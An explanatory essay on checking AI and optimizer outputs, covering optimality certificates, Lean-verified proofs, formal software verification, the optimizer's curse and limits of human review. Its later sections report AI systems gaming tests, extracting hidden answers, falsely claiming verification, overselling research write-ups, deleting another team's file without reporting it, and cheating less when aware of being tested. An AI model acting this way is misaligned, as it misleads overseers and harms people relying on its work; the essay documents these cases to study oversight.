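A solver returns x = 3 and y = 1. The manager can put these numbers into the constraints and see that the plan is possible, and that it earns 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. This does not rule out a better plan. To do that, the solver also returns the numbers 2, 0 and 1, one for each of the three limits. The manager takes the labour constraint twice, ignores the drying room and adds the raw material constraint once:

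2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3

3x + 2y ≤ 11

The left side is now the profit, so no plan that respects the limits can earn more than 11. The proposed plan earns 11, so it is optimal. The manager has confirmed this with school arithmetic, and the check is valid whether the solver used the simplex method, a neural network or a guess.

The same reasoning works for linear programs of any size. Write the problem as maximizing c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The certificate is a list p of nonnegative multipliers, one per constraint, for which Aᵀp ≥ c. Then

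c·x ≤ p·(Ax) ≤ p·b

for every permitted plan x. Any such p gives an upper limit on the objective, and every linear program that has an optimum also has a p whose limit equals it. With thousands of constraints a person would need a computer for the multiplication, but the checking program can be short and independent of the solver.

Checking that a plan is the best possible becomes harder when decisions come in whole units. Suppose the plant can make only whole tonnes and has raw material for 2.5 tonnes of the first product. The best plan is then x = 2 and y = 1, which earns 8. The tightest limit on profit from combining the constraints as before is about 9.83. Profit must be a whole number, so this rules out 10 but not 9. The manager can rule out 9 by noticing that 2.5 tonnes of material allows only 2 whole tonnes, but large problems may need an enormous number of such steps. InsideOpt's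 *Why Most OR "Explanations" Miss the Mark*, an article from an optimization software company, explains that nobody knows how to give short proofs of optimality for NP-hard problems in general, a class that includes many scheduling and location problems. Such proofs may not exist. An analyst can still report how far a plan might fall short of the best possible, as Brown and Rosenthal did for their client.

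A certificate applies only to the problem as written. If fumes from the plant's second product spoil the first when they share a drying room, and the written problem omits this, the plan fails even though the arithmetic is correct. A certificate also assumes the data are exact, so it doesn't protect against the tiny measurement errors that ruined the plan for PILOT4.

### A proof too long to read

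Mathematical proofs can work the same way. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check does not depend on how the proof was found, so it works even if people cannot read the model that produced the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish its 17 million lines, and would probably not understand them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

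People and software shared the work of certification. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Volunteers then put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

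*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check run on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels.

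A readable explanation has taken longer. Rubinstein began one with the help of several AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew for certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why in ordinary mathematics. Geoffrion's complaint about "what but not why" applies here too, but it matters less because people can rely on the theorem without the explanation.

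### What people still have to read

A checked proof is useful only if it proves the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

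That slip would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement, but one that made the theorem trivially true could go unnoticed. If the author had accidentally required a to be both above 0 and below 1, no whole number would qualify. The theorem would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof. This is the same kind of error as the missing constraint, and only a reader who knows what the author meant to state can catch it.

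Xena also describes a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

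Some statements are long because they need many new definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained every definition it needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. A company called Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

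People also have to trust the checker. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in Lean's checker, and some users worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI do this without being told to try, but thought the bugs needed a proper remedy. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that the official kernel checked this proof, that the proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the software that compiles con-leche could still contain a bug. Lean's developers therefore added a translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both versions.

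The result is a good example of truly independent critics, because several programs, written by different authors in different languages, would all have to fail on the same false step for it to be accepted. A kernel's task is also much narrower than that of Drexler's AI critics, and there is a definite standard for doing it correctly.

### Proofs about software

This kind of checking has more immediate uses in software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A language model may write nonsense, but the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

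Anthropic put this into practice with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs, and reported the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working from the compiled code that a processor runs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it.

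Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof covers every input up to a stated size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology site, describes how Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

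Using existing tests avoided the need to write each of the 123 specifications by hand, but it also limited what the proofs could establish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of conditions that programmers had written into the code. An image library that turned every picture upside down could still meet these guarantees unless one of those conditions checked the image's orientation.

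A proof can establish more when somebody has written down what the software should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for its data format. Most software has no such document, and its requirements are spread among old emails, habits and users' expectations. Someone would have to write them down before a machine could prove that the software meets them.

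### Forecasts that events soon score

Many useful answers come with no certificate. Nobody can prove on Monday where a hurricane will be on Thursday, and a reader has no obvious way to tell a good forecast from a plausible bad one. But people can check the forecast by Thursday night, when they know where the hurricane went.

People can therefore score an AI system that forecasts hurricanes by comparing the track it predicted with the one the storm took, even if they can't follow its calculations. Drexler's view that people can manage opaque components is easy to accept for a bounded service like this.

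Weather forecasts are unusually easy to score. Each storm is forecast many times, the outcome is clear within days, and the forecasts do not change the storm's path. Forecasters can also compare an AI model's forecasts with those of older models for the same storm to see which were more accurate.

A record of this kind is good evidence about common errors but weak evidence about rare ones. If a system fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5 percent. A reviewer who has seen 300 successes in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. Both conclusions also assume that future cases resemble past ones. People may most need a forecast for a kind of hurricane that appears nowhere in the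 data, so forecasters still have reason to compare the model's track with other evidence before an evacuation order.

### Tasks with no cheap test

A city might ask an AI system for a plan to protect its coast over the next fifty years. An engineer can check the budget and simulate a flood against the proposed walls. The plan's value also depends on whether residents will agree to move, whether later governments will maintain the pumps, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The engineer can't verify these with a proof checker or by waiting for the next storm.

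Progress in AI may not shorten the wait, since residents will not decide any faster whether to move when a better model writes the plan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace of society's transformation more than AI's capabilities do.

The lack of a quick, easy test also affects how developers train a system. With such a test, users can reject bad answers and developers can reward millions of good ones during training. Users and developers can do neither on that scale when every judgement needs an expert and a year of waiting.

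There is no sharp line between verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to test, and open-ended ones, whose answers are not. Researchers could score the matching of cases to people at Peru's environmental agency, a task that looked open-ended, by counting the cases finished on time, though this was slow. People can often make a task easier to verify by asking for predictions along with the plan, such as how many households will accept an offer to move in the first year.

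Tests can also shift a reviewer's attention too far. In a coastal plan, the height of the walls, the cost and the simulated flood damage are easy to check, and a reviewer who sees that the plan passed those tests may stop there. The tests would then have the same effect as the coefficients in the apartment experiments, which drew attention to the numbers and away from the three bathrooms.

For the rest of the plan, the reviewer has to read and judge the answer, as Anne did. But a fifty-year plan is much harder to judge than a menu, and a language model can write one in which every paragraph sounds reasonable. The city could build one stretch of the defences first and see how it performs, but that would take several winters.

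## Whether a wider search finds the errors reviewers miss

Someone who has to judge a coastal plan without testing it should also consider how the system found it. An optimizer may compare billions of plans and return only the one with the highest score, which is unlikely to be typical of the plans it compared.

This helped Dantzig, because maximization turned one wrong figure into an absurd 500 gallons of vinegar. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, mention similar absurdities in machine learning: a boat in a computer game that circled endlessly to hit the same target, and a language model whose barely readable summaries scored well on an automatic measure. They regard such failures as less harmful than others because people who recognize a bad output can reject it.

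Stronger optimization makes a faulty objective easier to notice when exploiting the fault further makes the answer look stranger. This didn't happen with PILOT4, whose fragile plan might have looked normal to any reader.

### A fault that outscores every sound answer

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a fault that no reviewer can see, and every such candidate scores higher than every sound one. The optimizer recommends the highest score, so it recommends a faulty candidate whenever its search meets at least one. If it examines n candidates drawn independently, the probability of this is

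1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for a reviewer who never sees the fault and for one who catches it nine times out of ten. When the second reviewer catches the fault, they reject the candidate and move on to the next in the ranking.

| Candidates searched | Faulty plan approved, reviewer never sees the fault | Faulty plan approved, reviewer misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
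| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

Neither reviewer gets worse from one row to the next. If n is the number of candidates searched, p is the share that are faulty, and m is the chance that the reviewer misses a fault, the probability of approving a faulty plan is about 1 − e^(−npm). This probability depends only on the product of the three numbers, so searching ten times as many candidates cancels the benefit of a reviewer who misses a tenth as many faults.

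Real optimizers move towards high scores rather than drawing candidates at random, so they would probably reach the faulty candidates sooner than these figures suggest. But the most important assumption is that the fault raises the score.

Missing constraints often raise the score, because meeting a constraint usually lowers it. The best plan without the constraint can never score worse than the best plan with it. Other hidden faults, such as a misprinted street name in a delivery plan, don't affect the score. The recommended plan then has the fault one time in 10,000, however wide the search. If a fault lowers the score, a wider search helps to weed it out.

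In an intermediate case, the scores of sound candidates follow a bell curve, and the fault raises a candidate's score by one standard deviation on average. With 10,000 candidates, the winner is faulty about 0.3 percent of the time, which is thirty times the share of faulty candidates in the search but far below 63 percent. The danger of a wide search therefore depends heavily on how much the hidden fault improves the score.

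### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A wide search can make its result look better than it is, even without any hidden fault. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because the winner is likely to be an option whose error happened to be favourable.

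*Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options each have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to about 1.5 standard deviations with ten equally good options and about 2.5 with a hundred.

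The excess shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because luck then decides fewer of the choices. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed after publication.

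Auctions show the same effect. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the company that most overestimates the size often wins. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in a 1969 sale of drilling rights in Alaska totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million.

Peru's environmental agency may have run into this problem when it chose the allocation with the highest projected productivity out of a hundred. If the allocations were about equally good and their errors were independent, the highest projection would have been about 2.5 standard deviations too high. But every allocation came from the same records, so the errors were probably not independent and the excess may have been much smaller.

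Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose plans of a certain kind save €10 million on average, with a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate V has an error with a standard deviation of σ. With normal distributions, the adjusted estimate in millions of euros is

10 + (V − 10) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In an example with τ = 1, one plan is close to current practice, so its error is small (σ = 0.5), and the formula reduces its estimate from 12 to 11.6. A second plan is unlike anything the company has tried, so its error is larger (σ = 2), and the formula reduces its estimate from 13 to 10.6. The company should therefore choose the first plan, even though the second had the higher original estimate. Brown and Rosenthal's limits on changes to an existing plan have a similar effect, because they also favour options whose value people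 can estimate well.

A simpler remedy is to evaluate the chosen plan again with fresh data. The errors in the new data did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. A pilot run does this, unless the organization pilots twenty plans and reports only the most successful.

Operations researchers have been slow to apply the lesson, even in *Management Science*, where Smith and Winkler published their warning. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on using data to make decisions that the journal had published in the previous decade. All but two estimated the benefit of a policy with a method that tends to exaggerate it in this way.

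*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) separates what a better search can fix from what it cannot. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the search finds a plan within δ of the highest estimate, then the chosen plan is worse than the best one by at most

2ε + δ

The estimate may understate the best plan by ε and overstate the chosen one by ε, which accounts for the 2ε. If ε is €2 million and δ is €3 million, the loss could reach €7 million. A perfect search reduces δ to zero but still leaves a possible loss of €4 million. A search that includes stranger plans may also increase ε, since nobody has experience with them.

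In Smith and Winkler's example, the curse affects only the estimate, because the three options are equally good. Searching more widely can also produce a worse choice. One common way to improve a language model's answers is to have it write n of them, score each with a second trained model, and keep the one with the highest score. *Decision System Engineering* cites a finding that this score keeps rising as n grows, but that the quality of the chosen answers, on a more reliable measure, peaks and then falls. Beyond that peak, the wider search mostly finds answers that the scoring model overrates.

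### Systems that game their tests

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do a model's calculations on graphics chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported Sakana's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. Outside users soon examined the code and found that some of the results were bogus. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a news report. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results.

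Sakana apologized and said that the system had found ways to exploit the test. It also said that it had closed many of the loopholes, in a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. When a company closes loopholes one at a time, the next search may find another, a risk that Arbital describes under "nearest unblocked strategy".

Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised set of tests for such programs, lists several of these tricks. In one, the kernel does nothing and passes because the test reads the kernel's output from memory that already contains the right answer. The Stanford team also provides a guide for checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense, much like Brown and Rosenthal's calculation with the world's steel.

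Sakana's error, like the vinegar, produced a result surprising enough to make people check it. Sakana's own staff had missed the problem, but strangers doubted the hundredfold speedup and could check it because they had access to the code. A false gain of 5 percent might have attracted no attention.

Such tricks can pass correctness tests. In the GSO benchmark, AI systems try to make existing software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, by GSO's developers, reports that up to 30 percent of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed. They added a detector that judges each attempt against written criteria.

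METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the same reason. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have overestimated the time horizon by a factor of at least 24.

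OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes similar behaviour inside the company, including cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. In one case, Sol changed a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. When the user challenged this, Sol found that the script had been given the known answer. OpenAI's automatic monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, flagged the case. OpenAI writes that the absolute rates are low, and advises users to supervise the model's work on long coding tasks.

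Evaluators can also set problems that have no honest solution, so that any apparent success points to a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives a hacking rate of 37.5 percent on impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to hack lowered the rates to 20 and 37.5 percent, respectively. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models hack in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

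METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults were obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious ones. This is a modern version of the vinegar argument. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since it would be hard to tell whether they had improved or only become harder to catch.

Some later models show far fewer of these errors. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published tests that put each model's agents through 25 scenarios several times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. One agent, asked to free up storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and then finished without reporting it. Yudkowsky had imagined almost the same failure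 in 2012, in a plan that freed storage by overwriting everyone's music.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a cheating rate of about 10 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, about a third of the rate for the next most honest model. The automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating. peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing and at first concluded that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. A quick human review had come close to overturning a correct verdict.

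In one of these test environments, adding a line that said it was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. It hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. But if the result holds up, a low cheating rate in a recognizable test may not mean a low rate in use. Operations researchers did not have this problem with pilot runs, because a linear program gives the same plan whether or not anyone is testing it.

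### Research reports that oversell their results

AI systems increasingly write the reports on their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how this affects a reviewer, using an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

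Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for its slower training and for work outside the task's scope. The write-ups made the results look better than this. Both models had deliberately produced the optimizer's curse by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Someone who runs the same method ten times and reports the best score should expect that score to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average through luck alone.

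In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also gave little credit to the earlier work behind their methods. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but that researchers had to check every result. Someone who read only the write-ups would have been unlikely to discover the reruns.

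A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method. That method was probably in its training data, but the model gave no source for it. Anyone who didn't know the original paper could have taken this for a discovery.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different kind of failure. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

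The agents had done all the engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents also abandoned attractive claims when their experiments did not support them. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ideas early and presented weak negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that a few failed signals could not show that no useful signal existed.

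These faults were plain to people who had spent months on the same questions. That is encouraging for review, but it sets a high standard for the reviewer, and most organizations that commission work from an AI system will not already have done the work themselves. The reviewers here also knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample.

The agents also had AI reviewers, who made many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But the AI reviewers listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. One AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. Choosing the most favorable of several reviews makes work look better than it is, as does choosing the luckiest of several training runs.

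### When approval becomes the objective

Dantzig's diet program recommended vinegar regardless of how his wife Anne would react. A linear program's objective doesn't include its reader's reaction, so a reviewer who is good at spotting its faults this year will be equally good at it next year. Many AI models are different because developers train them on human approval.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a scoring model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reviewers' judgement becomes the objective, so if they reward answers that only look correct as well as correct ones, training makes both more common.

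Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers can recognize 80 of the wrong ones. They catch 80 percent of the errors. Training on their approval removes those 80 and leaves the 20 they can't recognize, so the model is better but the reviewers now catch none of its errors. This happens even though the training rewards hidden errors no more than correct answers. If hidden errors also make an answer more attractive, their number will grow. Drexler's rule of scoring advice by the value it would have if followed avoids rewarding that attractiveness, but someone still has to measure the value.

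People's preferences are also less stable than this method assumes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants compared pieces of text and Wu then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps.

Wen and colleagues tried to measure how such training affects reviewers. They gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems, then compared the verdicts with the known correct results. After the model's training, people approved its answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. People also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers.

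A later examination of the code casts doubt on how much of this effect came from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading task cut its stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the scoring model did not see the stories. When they gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the scoring model, and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the signs of reward hacking disappeared.

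They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human reviewers. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result makes the original study weak evidence about well-designed training on questions with known answers.

But the original setup may still resemble some real work. Its scoring model lacked the information to identify the correct answer, so it could reward only what sounded right. Someone rating fifty-year coastal plans has much the same problem. The repaired experiment suggests that training on approval works well when the scorer has the information to recognize a correct answer, which is also when review works best.

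Organizations can keep human review useful by leaving some checks out of training. Experts without a time limit could examine a random sample of answers, and developers could use the results to evaluate the system but not to reward it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this idea to agents that repeatedly improve software. The researchers held back a set of realistic tasks and used them to detect cases where an agent had raised its score on an easily computed measure without improving the software.

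### AI critics

Drexler proposed that AI critics could help people find faults, and experiments have now tested this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than people working alone. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. The critics reported some bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

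Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed different errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports similar figures for other fields, where the best model caught 71.6 percent of errors and all the models combined caught 83.3 percent.

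This is a large improvement over a single tired reader, and the best reviewer in Litvak's test cost only about 30 cents a paper. But it made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct, so we don't know how much human attention they would take up. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had trouble with this kind of list.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader might have asked whether they had left out unfavourable results, but none of the AI reviewers did. A missing constraint is also an omission, so AI reviewers may be worst at finding the fault that matters most here.

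Evidence from software projects supports this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a particular project. People had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. The best of three AI reviewers raised 3.9 percent of these, and the three together raised 6.9 percent. About a quarter of the human comments concerned missing content, compared with only 5 percent of the AI comments, which dealt more with formatting and broken references.

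The gap between 93 percent and 7 percent probably comes mostly from the kind of fault. Litvak's errors were deliberate changes to finished papers, and many left a contradiction or an obvious mistake in the text. But whether a project needs a certain rule depends on how its members work, which may not be recorded in the file. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists compare human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code, which is tedious work that people often skip, but for which all the necessary information is available.

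A sensible division of labour would have critics look for faults visible in the document, as a proof checker checks the steps of a proof, and leave people more time to look for what it leaves out.

Critics reduce the effect of a wide search but do not remove it. If a set of critics missed 7 percent of hidden faults, as Litvak's did with planted errors, the earlier formula gives a 50 percent chance of approving a faulty plan after a search of 100,000 candidates, compared with over 99.99 percent without critics. The benefit could be smaller if developers use the critics' verdicts to choose among the candidates, because the search then favours plans whose faults the critics miss. Developers can avoid this by showing at least one critic only the finished plan.

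## Whether review can keep pace with AI deployment

Even a reviewer who recognized every fault would need time to check each answer. Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a day, such as whether to grant refunds, and a person needs two minutes to check one. Checking them all takes about 3,333 hours, so the organization needs 417 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If it doubles the number of decisions, it needs another 417 reviewers, although the extra computing may cost very little.

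Reviewers can save time by checking a sample of decisions. Four or five people can check 1,000 a day. If a fault occurs at random in a share p of decisions, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one faulty decision is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| How often the fault occurs | Faulty decisions a day | Chance that the day's sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
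| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1% |

Checking a sample can show that a common fault exists, but it doesn't stop the faulty decisions outside the sample. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and reviewers check a random 1% of them, a fault in one decision in 1,000 will usually get past them about 99 times for each case they find that day. A fault in one decision in 100,000 will take about 100 days on average to turn up in a sample, and by then it will have affected about 100 people. That is tolerable if the fault is a wrong refund from a shop, but not if it is a fatal dose in a hospital.

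These figures also assume that the reviewer notices the fault. If reviewers catch only half the faulty decisions they see, the 63 percent falls to 39 percent. An organization can improve its chances by checking large or unusual decisions more often, but it has to know beforehand what a suspicious decision looks like.

### Approving a rule instead of each answer

When there are too many answers to approve one by one, people instead approve the rule that produces them. They inspect the rule, limit what it may do, and monitor the results. Stock markets adopted this approach for automated trading before modern AI.

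In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. Brokers must review those controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at a large broker that did this badly.

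Knight had a program that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician missed one of Knight's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders.

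Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. This left it with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, on which it lost over $460 million. That is about $10 million a minute, so the two minutes the refund reviewer spends on one decision would have cost Knight about $20 million.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked,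 and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Simple checks would have helped Knight, but they needed to be in place beforehand. According to the SEC, having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. Knight also had no control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the program when it behaved strangely.

Approving a rule can be as superficial as approving an answer. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012 without noticing that it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, not that its controls complied. Earlier reviews had checked that existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on test data by mistake. It repaired that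 system without asking whether other systems could send bad orders, much as Dantzig limited the bran and then got molasses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Attention under load

Many organizations still ask a person to approve each decision. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how well people supervise automated systems. People monitor a system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They also show automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

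Experts and beginners are prone to both failings. Simple practice does not cure the inattention, and neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. The bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may add less protection than if the two checks were independent.

The problem can be severe in software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

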